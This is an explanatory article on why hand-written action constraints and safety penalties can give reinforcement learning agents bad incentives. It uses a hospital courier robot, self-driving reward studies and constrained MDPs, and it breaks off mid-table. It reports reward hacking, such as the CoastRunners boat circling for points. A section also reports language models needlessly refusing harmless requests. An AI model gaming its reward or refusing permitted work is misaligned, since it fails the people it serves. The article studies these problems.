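# Why hand-written constraints and safety penalties can give reinforcement learning agents bad incentives

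## What are action constraints and safety penalties?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to increase its total reward in later attempts. Nobody has to show the program how to do the task, so it can find methods its designers never thought of. This is useful, but some of those methods hurt people or break things.

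Designers commonly use two simple, hand-written safeguards against unsafe behaviour. An action constraint is a rule that forbids or replaces certain actions, whatever the program would have chosen. A safety penalty reduces the reward whenever a sensor or log records a specified unsafe event. Most of the problems with both arise because they leave the program's original goal in place. Training still rewards the same task, so it can favour harmful behaviour that obeys the rule or earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

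### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is everything it acts on. For a robot that carries medicines round a hospital, the environment is the corridors, the doors and the people. The state is the situation at one moment, including where the robot is and who is in front of it. An action is something the agent can do next, such as turning left or stopping. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is the part that training changes. A policy can be a short table or a large neural network, and it can choose partly by chance, for example by turning left seven times out of ten.

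An agent receives reward step by step. The return is the total reward over an episode (one complete run of the task), and the agent is trained to increase that total. The policy with the highest return may therefore include steps that earn no reward, such as waiting for a trolley to pass.

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give it as a list of five items, (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for that action in that state. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to a simplification in P: the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π(a | s) gives the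 probability of each action in each state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return,

J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance decides. Short episodes can do without the discounting. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments on boards of at most ten by ten cells, pay 50 for reaching the goal and take off 1 for every step, so an agent that gets there in ten steps has a return of 40.

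### The hospital courier

Suppose the hospital robot has only three policies open to it. The figures are invented, and each trip is one episode.

| Policy | Return per trip | Chance of a collision per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Short cut through a ward | 10 | 0.10 |
| Careful route | 6 | 0.03 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |

The reward depends on delivery and speed, and collisions don't change it. The hospital would prefer the careful route, which delivers the medicines with a small risk. Over 100 trips, the careful route has a return of 600 and an average of three collisions, while the short cut has a return of 1,000 and an average of ten. If training succeeds in raising the return, the agent will learn to take the short cut.

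This reward gives an incentive for the short cut. A training objective gives an incentive for a behaviour when policies that show it score higher, and here the short cut scores 10 rather than 6. The incentive is a property of the objective, so it would exist even if nobody trained a robot on it. It doesn't depend on the robot being impatient or caring about anything.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) also bases its formal definitions on what the best-scoring policies do. One of its examples is an imaginary university that trains a model to predict applicants' grades, with accuracy as the only objective. In this example, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. The objective can then give the model an incentive to respond to race, meaning that every optimal policy's predictions would change if race changed. The definition doesn't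 require the model to be prejudiced. Whether a given learning algorithm actually ends up with this behaviour depends on the algorithm and on how long the training runs.

### Why designers add safeguards

The courier's reward has a kind of gap that is hard to avoid. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose reward depends only on moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. Breaking the vase doesn't lower the reward, so even a tiny gain in speed is enough to make knocking it over the better choice. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the others.

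Leike and colleagues built a small version of this. In one of their gridworlds, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a longer path that pushes it sideways and leaves it movable. The agent's reward ignores the box, but a second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 10 if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up stuck against a wall. Across the environments where the visible and hidden scores differed, two standard learning algorithms of the time learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score. The researchers expected this, since neither algorithm had any information about the hidden score. The result is modest, but it shows that better learning does not make up for what the reward leaves out.

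The obvious way to discourage a harm is to add a negative reward for it, which is called a safety penalty. As Amodei and colleagues say, a designer who worries in advance that an agent might knock over a vase can always add a negative reward for doing so.

A penalty does little about the other problem, which is that an agent learning by trial and error may try dangerous actions. A common method, ε-greedy exploration, usually takes the action that looks best so far but sometimes takes a random one, regardless of the danger. A bad random action might only lose points in a video game, but it can crash a real helicopter. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent with no outside knowledge has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. If the courier spent its first 300 trips choosing among its three policies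 at random, about 100 trips each, it would cause 13 collisions on average before it had learned much. The penalty for a collision comes afterward, so it can only influence later trips.

Amodei and colleagues give the example of a learning helicopter with a hard-coded override. The helicopter follows its policy until it gets too close to the ground, when a fixed routine takes over and spins the propellers to gain height. They think such overrides work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, which gets harder to ensure as the setting gets more complex.

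### Where each method acts

A safety filter enforces an action constraint. It sits between the agent and the environment, checks each action the policy proposes, and may send a different one to the environment.

The simplest filter deletes forbidden actions and shares out their probability among the rest. In Langlois and Everitt's formula, the agent executes an allowed action a in state s with probability π(a | s) / Z, where Z is the total probability that the policy gave to allowed actions, and executes a forbidden action with probability zero. Suppose the courier's policy, midway through training, picks the short cut with probability 0.7, the careful route with 0.2 and parking with 0.1. A rule against entering the ward removes the short cut, so Z is 0.3 and the robot now takes the careful route two times in three and stays parked one time in three. The policy itself still gives the short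 cut a probability of 0.7. If a state has no allowed actions, Z is zero and the formula is undefined, so the designer must supply a default, as *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) does in its version of the same rule.

Other filters act after the agent has chosen an action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) covers both arrangements. A "shield" placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions, while one placed after it replaces the agent's choice only if that choice is unsafe. Robots mostly use continuous commands, such as speeds and joint forces, which can't be listed one by one, so the filter may instead change the command to a nearby allowed one. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a further type, the predictive filter, which allows a command only if the agent would still have a workable backup manoeuvre that ends in a known safe region.

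None of this changes the task reward function, r. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) writes the filter's output as φ(s, a) when the policy proposes action a in state s. The agent then receives r(s, φ(s, a)), the original reward for the action it actually takes. If a courier proposes the short cut and the filter puts it on the careful route, it gets 6, but r makes the ward no less attractive than before.

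With a safety penalty it is the other way round. Every action stays available and goes through exactly as the policy chose it, and the reward changes:

R′ = R − c × h.

R is the original reward, h is the harm recorded at that step (often just 1 if the unsafe event happened and 0 otherwise), and c is the penalty coefficient, a fixed number that sets how much reward the agent loses for each recorded event. The courier can still drive through the ward, but it loses c whenever the system logs a collision. The penalty affects its behaviour only to the extent that training responds to the lost reward.

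*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a safety penalty to train a safety filter, which shows that the two methods can be nested. Its reward function subtracts a fixed amount, k₁, whenever the system breaks one of its limits, "regardless of magnitude", so a tiny violation is penalized as much as a large one. Other terms penalize the filter for changing the command the system would otherwise have followed and reward it for leaving that command unchanged when it is safe. A filter trained on a penalty inherits any flaws in that penalty. Someone also has to choose k₁, and a penalty of the wrong size causes other problems.

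A working filter keeps the courier out of the ward from the first day, even while its policy is still close to random. With a penalty, the courier enters the ward until it learns that doing so lowers its total reward, and it keeps entering if the penalty is too small to outweigh the gain. Oh and colleagues therefore prefer filters where a single failure would be catastrophic, arguing that methods which only limit the expected cost of failure still permit it on individual runs.

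### Where the division comes from

In a 2015 survey, García and Fernández divided safe reinforcement learning methods into those that change the criterion the agent optimises and those that keep the criterion but change how the agent explores. Safety penalties belong to the first group. In the survey's general form, the agent maximises expected return minus a coefficient times a measure of risk, such as the variance of the return or the probability of ending in an error state. Overrides fit the classification less well, but they are closest to a method in the second group called "teacher advice", in which a person or a simple controller supplies actions while the agent learns.

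Both families include much more than the two hand-written methods. The first also covers worst-case criteria and problems that maximise return subject to a separate limit on another quantity, and the second includes learning from demonstrations. The families also overlap. García and Fernández acknowledge that changing the criterion also changes the exploration. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), a later paper on filters in training, relabels the families "reward shaping" and "safe exploration", which is closer to the contrast between changing the agent's reward and restricting its actions. Amodei and colleagues discuss the two methods separately, the negative reward for the vase under side effects and the helicopter's override under exploration.

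### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is scoring highly on the reward as written while failing at what the designer wanted. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

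*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical definition of the problem. It calls a proxy, the reward the designer wrote down, "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return of the true reward, which is what the designer cares about. When all policies are compared, including those that act partly at random, a proxy can be unhackable only if one of the two reward functions is constant and so gives no guidance. Otherwise, some change of policy improves the proxy return and worsens the true return, though training won't necessarily find that change and the damage may not be large.

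*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical test for whether reward hacking has happened. It counts a policy trained on the proxy as reward hacking if its true reward is lower than that of an ordinary base policy, such as typical human driving. The courier's base policy could be the careful route, which human porters might already use. The short cut would then be reward hacking if the hospital would not accept seven more collisions per 100 trips in exchange for the faster deliveries.

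Adding a safety penalty produces a new reward, R − c × h, which is probably a better proxy than the old one. It is still a proxy because the designer picks c by hand and h counts only recorded events. A safety filter leaves the old proxy unchanged and restricts which policies the agent can use to pursue it.

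## How large must a safety penalty be?

A designer who adds a safety penalty has to choose the penalty coefficient c. If c is too small, the agent gets more reward by accepting the harm, and if c is too large, it gets more reward by not doing the task. The range in between depends on the task's rewards and risks, which the designer may not know and which can change later.

### The courier's window

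Suppose the hospital courier now receives a penalty of c for every collision. Its average penalty per trip is c times the chance of a collision, so the short cut has an average return of 10 − 0.10c, the careful route has 6 − 0.03c, and parking still has 0.

The careful route scores higher than the short cut when 6 − 0.03c > 10 − 0.10c, which simplifies to 0.07c > 4, or c above about 57. It scores higher than parking when 6 − 0.03c > 0, or c below 200. The hospital therefore gets the behaviour it wants only when c is between about 57 and 200.

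| c | Short cut | Careful route | Parked | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 5.4 | 0 | Short cut |
| 50 | 5 | 4.5 | 0 | Short cut |
| 110 | −1 | 2.7 | 0 | Careful route |
| 250 | −15 | −1.5 | 0 | Parked |

Each edge of the window is the amount of reward the robot gives up per collision avoided when it switches to a safer behaviour. Switching from the short cut to the careful route gives up 4 units of reward and avoids 0.07 collisions, or about 57 units per collision. Parking gives up another 6 units to avoid the last 0.03 collisions, or 200 units per collision. By choosing c, the designer sets how much reward avoiding a collision is worth, and training then favours any precaution that gives up less than c per collision avoided. A parked robot is therefore not always a sign of a mistake. If the hospital thought a collision was as bad as losing 50 careful deliveries (300 units),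 it should leave the robot parked.

The calculation is easy here because the returns and risks of all three policies are known. In practice, the designer has to guess them for policies that the agent hasn't learned yet. These returns and risks can also change, and a coefficient of 110, which is well within the original window, can then become too small or too large.

| Change | Values of c for which the careful route wins | Best policy at c = 110 |
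|---|---|---|
| None | 57 to 200 | Careful route |
| Every delivery pays double | 114 to 400 | Short cut |
| Both routes become twice as risky | 29 to 100 | Parked |
| Only the careful route becomes riskier (0.05) | 80 to 120 | Careful route |
| Only the careful route becomes riskier (0.06) | None | Parked |

In the last row, no coefficient makes the careful route the single best policy. It can be the single best only if it earns more reward per expected collision than the short cut. At first it earned 200 per expected collision, compared with 100 for the short cut, but at a risk of 0.06 it also earns 100.

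### Penalties in self-driving research

Published reward functions have often had collision penalties that were far too small. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) surveyed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars, including every one they had found at a leading robotics or machine learning venue and some from specialist driving venues. They examined ten closely, mostly by writing to their authors, because only one of the ten fully described its reward function and training set-up. They had enough information to calculate returns for nine.

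Knox and colleagues compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second, but seven of the nine reward functions they checked gave the crash a higher return. This can happen when the reward for the first half of the journey is larger than the collision penalty. The researchers did not calculate returns for the nine papers outside their group of ten, but from reading the reward functions they expected a similar proportion to fail.

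They then asked how safely a car would have to drive before driving scored better than parking. Write G for the return of a whole trip, and suppose that a car which sets off either succeeds, with probability p, or crashes halfway. Driving and parking are equally good when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Solving for p gives the indifference point:

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)].

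Knox and colleagues converted this into kilometres per crash. At the indifference point, there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash. Each successful trip covers the full distance d and each trip that ends in a crash covers half of it, so the car drives (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × d per crash. The upper edge of the courier's window, c = 200, is also an indifference point, where the careful route is exactly as good as parking.

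Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving scored better than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. The comparison is rough. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is an estimate, made by multiplying the ordinary rate for their age by 37, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. But together these approximations would have to be wrong by a factor of 2,000 before even the strictest function matched the standard of a drunk teenager.

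The same test works on newer reward functions. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trains simulated drivers with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision. If parking scores 0 and a crash ends the trip, driving breaks even with parking when p, the chance of finishing the trip, is 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43. At that point the car covers only 1.25 trip lengths per crash. The simulator actually lets a car continue after a collision, so a car that hits something once and still reaches the goal scores 0.25, which also beats parking. The agents can still learn to drive well under this reward, since a clean trip scores 1. But with a goal reward of 1, a designer would need a penalty of about 1,000 to make parking score higher than driving whenever the car crashed more than once per 1,000 trip lengths.

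A practical objection to penalties of that size is that they can prevent an agent from learning to drive. The agent starts out driving badly, and if the collision penalty is large, it can correctly learn that staying still earns more reward on average than driving at its current skill level. It then stops moving, gets no more practice and never improves. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. They object to keeping the penalty low permanently because the right low value depends on how well the agent currently drives, whereas the reward should describe the task.

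Suppose the courier robot steers so badly at first that even the careful route has a 0.20 chance of a collision. Taking that route beats parking only if the penalty coefficient c is below 30. Once the robot can steer, c has to be above 57 to keep it out of the ward. No fixed coefficient meets both conditions, but one that rises as the robot learns to steer can.

A later experiment supports the idea of starting from a competent policy. *Trajectory First* (2025) greatly increased the collision penalty for a simulated robot that had to press a button. An existing method, Domino, learned policies that avoided all contact, even with the button, and had returns near zero. The paper's own method starts from behaviour that already earns a high reward. Its returns also fell, but all the policies it learned still pressed the button.

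### Tuning by trial and error

Designers mostly find a coefficient by training an agent, watching what it does and adjusting the numbers. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had worked this way. But a penalty tuned like this suits the learning algorithm, test environment and length of training that the designer used. If the final agent trains for longer or works in a different environment, the penalty may no longer be the right size.

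In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) compared a tuned penalty with a safety filter on four simulated tasks. In two of them, the agent moved a ball towards a changing target inside a bounded region, and in the other two it steered a spaceship between walls. Crossing a boundary or touching a wall ended the episode. The penalty was a reward of −1 near the boundary in the ball tasks and −1,000 near the walls in the spaceship tasks, matching the scale of the task rewards. The researchers kept those amounts fixed and tuned the width of the penalised strip, trying six widths with ten training runs for each.

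At every width, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation. There was no clear trend from narrow to wide, and each task had a different best width. The researchers then compared the best width for each task with a filter that changed the agent's action only as much as needed to keep it within the limits. With the filter, the agent never violated a limit in any of the ten runs on any of the four tasks. It also learned faster, and in the spaceship tasks only the agent with the filter learned to reach the target. In those tasks, the penalty did worse than no safeguard, with heavily negative returns.

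The filter had a head start, because Dalal and colleagues first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task to teach it how actions affect the distance to each boundary. Those episodes could themselves end in a violation, but the count of zero violations excludes them. The tasks also suited a filter, because the agent could avoid the danger by correcting one action or a few. The researchers never varied the size of the penalty, so a different size might have worked. Their results show only that a penalty of a sensible-looking size can fail however carefully someone tunes the area it covers.

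Recent work has varied the size and still found no dependable setting:

- *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) raised a collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10 for an agent moving among pillars, with ten training runs at each level. Neither increase produced the clearance that came from a separate reward term based on the agent's position. The researchers could not rule out that a still larger penalty would work, but noted that it might drown out the reward for reaching the goal.
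- *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) trained a car to recover from a skid while avoiding a collision. Raising the weight on safety from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered the success rate, probably because the car became too cautious to complete the manoeuvre.
- *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried eight penalty multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000, choosing a value separately for each environment. It capped the multiplier at the largest value up to which the agent kept more than 75 per cent of the return it earned with no penalty. In CarGoal, a navigation task, no tested value met the selection rule, and the researchers fell back on 0.3, the smallest.

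The pillar result also shows why a larger penalty may not help. A penalty for contact gives the agent no information until it touches something, so the agent can learn to avoid contact without learning to keep a comfortable distance.

### Calculating the penalty in advance

If the designer knows enough about the environment, it is possible to calculate a sufficient penalty instead of searching for one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) did this for a setting in which an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses a fixed amount, K, at every later step. Suppose an unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps. At best, the agent collects the highest possible reward, r_max, for H steps and then loses K for ever. An agent that stays safe collects at least the lowest reward, r_min, at every step. Comparing the two discounted totals shows that safety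 always wins if

K > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty K must exceed about 0.11 if the disaster comes within 10 steps, and about 1.7 if it can take 100. The penalty must grow with the delay because discounting makes distant losses count for less. The calculation also holds only if a safe agent can always stay safe, which isn't true of a robot in a crowded corridor.

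Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allowed for chance. They define a safe policy as one that makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible, from every starting point. Their "minmax penalty" is a reward for unsafe states that is low enough to make every optimal policy safe, whatever the task rewards are within a known range:

minmax penalty = min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C}.

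R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards for one step. D, the diameter, is the longest average time an episode takes to end, over all starting states and all policies that eventually end it. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is the smallest difference in that chance over all pairs of policies, where each pair is compared at the state where they differ most. In the paper's example, C is 1 when outcomes are deterministic and approaches 0 as they become more random.

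The formula is a worst-case version of the courier calculation, in which the lower end of the window was the reward given up (4) divided by the risk avoided (0.07). D × (R_max − R_min) is the most reward one policy could gain over another before the episode ends, and C is the least risk a safer policy could remove.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues give the example of a chain of four states in which every step has a reward of −1. The goal is two steps from the start and an unsafe state is one step away. If entering the unsafe state also has a reward of −1, the best policy goes straight into it, since that ends the episode soonest. When moves always work, D is 2 and C is 1, so the formula gives a penalty above 2, which is the exact threshold. If each move has a 25 per cent chance of going wrong, C falls to 0.5 and the formula gives a penalty above 4, but calculating the returns directly shows that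 anything above about 2.33 is enough. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any penalty below the formula's value leaves the optimal policy unsafe, but in this example penalties between about 2.33 and 4 make it safe. The formula is better understood as giving a sufficient penalty that can be larger than necessary.

To use the formula, the designer must already have a list of the unsafe states and, to work out C, must know how every policy's episodes end from every state. Nangue Tasse and colleagues accept that the quantities in the formula are hard to estimate from experience. In practice, their algorithm sets C to 1 and replaces the rest of the formula with the gap between the lowest and highest returns the agent has learned to predict. This estimate can grow as the agent enters unsafe states, so the agent still has to cause some of the harm while it learns.

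Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, with any collision ending the episode. Over ten runs, it failed far less often than three established methods, including two designed to keep a measured cost under a limit, but it earned less reward. When collisions no longer ended the episode, the algorithm was still safer than the other methods but struggled to earn reward. The theory covers only unsafe states that end the episode, and it treats them all as equally bad, though the researchers note that breaking a vase and hitting a baby should not count the same.

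Their definition of safety also avoids the difficulty in the courier example. They assume that a policy that never finishes its task scores infinitely badly, which rules out waiting forever. But if the courier can end a trip harmlessly by staying parked, parking has the lowest possible risk. Any penalty that guarantees a "safe" policy must then be above 200, and the hospital's robot would never deliver anything.

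Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) faced a related problem in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, where the agent must maximise return while keeping a measured cost under a limit. Their penalty coefficient must be at least as large as the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which is roughly the extra return the agent could earn if the designer raised the limit by one unit. Nobody knows that number before solving the problem. Another setting, which controls how strongly their method rewards staying below the limit, also needed tuning. In two simulated running tasks, a value of 0.1 gave higher rewards but frequent violations, while 0.5 kept the cost under control.

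### Needless refusals by language models

A language model that refuses harmless requests has a problem like the parked courier's. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, scoring their answers. If a harmful answer loses many points and a helpful one gains few, refusing is a reliable way to score well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's earlier safety training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. This works badly for subjects such as biology and computer security, where the same question can come from a student or an attacker. The developer has to choose between a model that refuses many legitimate questions and one that sometimes gives out dangerous details. OpenAI's o3 model, trained in this way, gave full instructions for igniting a firework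 compound in response to one request, but refused a slightly more suspicious wording of the same request.

Needless refusals are now rare on older tests but can still be common on sensitive subjects. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models in August 2026 and found that they refused few of the harmless but risky-sounding requests in the older tests. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 per cent of harmless biology prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7 per cent, though the set had only 12 such prompts, each tried five times.

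Refusing more often does not in itself make a model safer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. Rates of needless refusal ranged from 0.26 to 40.70 per cent and had almost no correlation with rates of compliance with harmful requests (r = −0.032). Airavata had the highest rate of needless refusal but still complied with 11.70 per cent of the harmful requests. Qwen-2.5-7B had a needless refusal rate of 0.80 per cent and complied with 0.16 per cent of the harmful requests.

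These tests measure the behaviour, but they don't show how much of it comes from an oversized penalty, because they don't reveal how a developer set its training rewards. A refusal can also come from a safety filter, a separate classifier that some providers run to block requests. Jordan logged these blocks separately from the models' own refusals, and changing the penalty used to train the model would not remove them.

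OpenAI responded by changing the form of the reward, and used the new form for GPT-5. In what Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion training, one grader scores an answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1, another scores its safety from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. An answer therefore earns nothing if it is clearly dangerous or completely unhelpful. The helpfulness score also gives credit for explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer alternative, so the model can earn more by doing either than by giving a bare refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader shift from bare refusals towards explanations and alternatives.

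Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic to compare two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training. The new version was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and about as safe on the rest. On a smaller sample about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90 per cent of the new version's answers safe, against 87 per cent of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. The automated grader's helpfulness scores rose most on malicious requests, partly because its scale gives a bare refusal the lowest possible mark.

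Multiplying the scores removes the penalty coefficient, but the designer still has to decide how much safety to trade for helpfulness. Suppose a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, and a more general answer scores 0.7 and 1. The general answer wins, by 0.7 to 0.5. If the safety grader were more lenient and gave the full answer 0.8, the full answer would win. The designer now has to judge how bad a borderline answer is when setting the grading scale, rather than when choosing the coefficient.

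## Can a fixed penalty express a safety requirement?

A hospital could require that its courier robot collide on no more than 5 per cent of trips. This limit rules out every policy with a higher collision rate, however much reward it earns. A safety penalty that subtracts a fixed amount c from the reward for each collision doesn't rule out any policy, because enough extra reward can always make up for the collisions.

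The 5 per cent is a constraint level, the maximum amount of a stated harm that a solution may cause, however much it gains. When a range of penalty coefficients works, a penalty may produce behaviour that also meets the limit, but sometimes no coefficient produces the behaviour the limit requires.

### A careful route that no penalty selects

Suppose building work slows the careful route, so that its return falls from 6 to 2. Its collision chance is still 0.03, and the other two policies are unchanged.

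| c | Short cut | Careful route | Parked | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | Short cut |
| 90 | 1 | −0.7 | 0 | Short cut |
| 100 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Short cut and parked tie |
| 110 | −1 | −1.3 | 0 | Parked |

By the same calculation as before, the careful route scores highest only if c is both above about 114 and below about 67, which is impossible. Yet if the robot has to use the same policy on every trip, the careful route is the best one that meets the 5 per cent limit.

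A graph of return against collision chance shows why. Parking is at (0, 0) and the short cut is at (0.10, 10), so the straight line between them has a height of 3 at the careful route's collision chance of 0.03. The careful route was above that line when its return was 6, but is below it now that its return is 2. Policies that score equally under a penalty of c lie on a line of slope c, so the best policy is the first point a ruler touches when lowered at that slope. Whatever the slope, the ruler touches parking or the short cut before it reaches the careful route.

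The robot can do better than the careful route if it may vary its behaviour between trips. If it takes the short cut on a random half of its trips and stays parked on the others, its average return is 5 and it collides on 5 per cent of trips, which is exactly the limit. But setting c = 100 doesn't make the robot prefer this mixture, because the short cut and parking then both score 0, and so does every mixture of them. Taking the short cut every time, which exceeds the limit, scores just as well.

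The hospital might dislike a robot that leaves half the medicines undelivered. If so, the fault is in the task reward, under which an average of 5 is better than a reliable 2, and adding a limit doesn't correct it.

### The case against fixed penalties

In *Position*, a paper about training neural networks, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement. They start from the problem of minimising a loss f(x), where x is the network's parameters, while keeping g(x) at or below a constraint level ε. The fixed-penalty version minimises f(x) + c × g(x), which does not include ε.

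A fixed penalty can express a safety limit in a convex problem if the designer knows the right coefficient. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For example, suppose we want to minimise f(x) = (x − 2)² while keeping g(x) = x at or below 1. The best x is 1, though it would be 2 without the limit. If we replace the limit with a penalty and minimise f(x) + c·g(x), the minimum is at x = 2 − c/2, so c = 2 gives the right answer. A coefficient of 1 gives x = 1.5, which breaks the limit, and a coefficient of 3 gives x = 0.5, which meets the limit but makes f larger than necessary.

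Deep learning problems are rarely convex. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example in which every penalty coefficient fails. The goal is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below ε. As x grows, the cosine falls and the sine rises, so for ε = 0.5 the best allowed value is x = π/6, where the sine reaches 0.5 and the loss is about 0.87.

The penalised problem minimises cos(x) + c × sin(x). For c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is 1 and breaks the limit. For c above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the sine is 0 but the loss has risen to 1. At c = 1, both ends are minima. No value of c puts the minimum at the solution, π/6, just as no penalty makes the slow careful route the best choice for the courier. A designer can't easily check for this problem in advance, because that requires knowing how loss trades off against harm near the limit, which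 means solving the constrained problem first.

Even when a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can take several full training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a network that had to have at least half its parameters set to zero. A search that halved the range of possible coefficients each time took seven full training runs to find an acceptable one.

In another test, they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 penalty coefficients across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54 per cent, while the other six pushed it to 75 per cent or more. A method that adjusted the coefficient during training came within one percentage point of the target for 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid. That method reached 84 per cent accuracy, against 74 per cent for the fixed penalty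 that came closest to the target. The researchers concede that a finer search might well have found a working coefficient, so the test is evidence that fixed penalties are hard to tune, but it doesn't prove that they must fail on this problem.

Their other objection is that a penalty weakens accountability, because lowering its coefficient relaxes the safety requirement but can pass for routine tuning. In the original courier example, an engineer who cut c from 110 to 50 to speed up deliveries would raise the collision rate from 3 to 10 per cent without editing any stated safety limit. With a constraint level of 5 per cent, the engineer would have to change the 5 to a 10, and other people could see the change and object. This objection is weaker if the hospital tests the finished robot against a written limit, which it can do however it trained the robot, and the danger is greatest if nobody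 wrote a limit down.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty suits a quantity the designer is willing to trade against performance, and that moderate tuning is often good enough. Their criticism doesn't apply to methods that penalise only the amount by which a quantity exceeds its limit, because those methods keep the limit in the problem.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process builds the limit into a reinforcement learning problem. It adds two items to the usual list (S, A, P, R, γ): a cost function C(s, a), which measures the harm at each step, and a constraint level d. If J_C(π) is the expected total cost under policy π, the problem is to

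maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

For the courier, C is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and d is 0.05 per trip, assuming at most one collision per trip. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) suggests that the problems people want to solve are often easiest to specify with more than one objective.

The standard way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method, which replaces the fixed coefficient c with a multiplier λ that changes during training. The method is based on the Lagrangian,

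L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d),

and repeats a short cycle:

1. Start with λ = 0, so that there is no penalty.
2. Train a policy on the reward R − λC. This also maximises the Lagrangian, since the remaining term, λd, is the same for every policy.
3. Run the policy and measure its average cost.
4. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C(π) − d)), where η is a step size.
5. Return to step 2 with the new λ.

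If the policy breaks the limit, λ rises, which increases the next policy's penalty for each unit of harm. If the policy is safer than the limit requires, λ falls, but never below zero. Practical algorithms often change the policy only slightly between updates of λ, because training a new policy to completion each time would be slow.

With the slow careful route and a step size of 600, the courier's training goes like this:

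| Round | λ | Best policy | Collision rate | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Short cut | 0.10 | +30 |
| 2 | 30 | Short cut | 0.10 | +30 |
| 3 | 60 | Short cut | 0.10 | +30 |
| 4 | 90 | Short cut | 0.10 | +30 |
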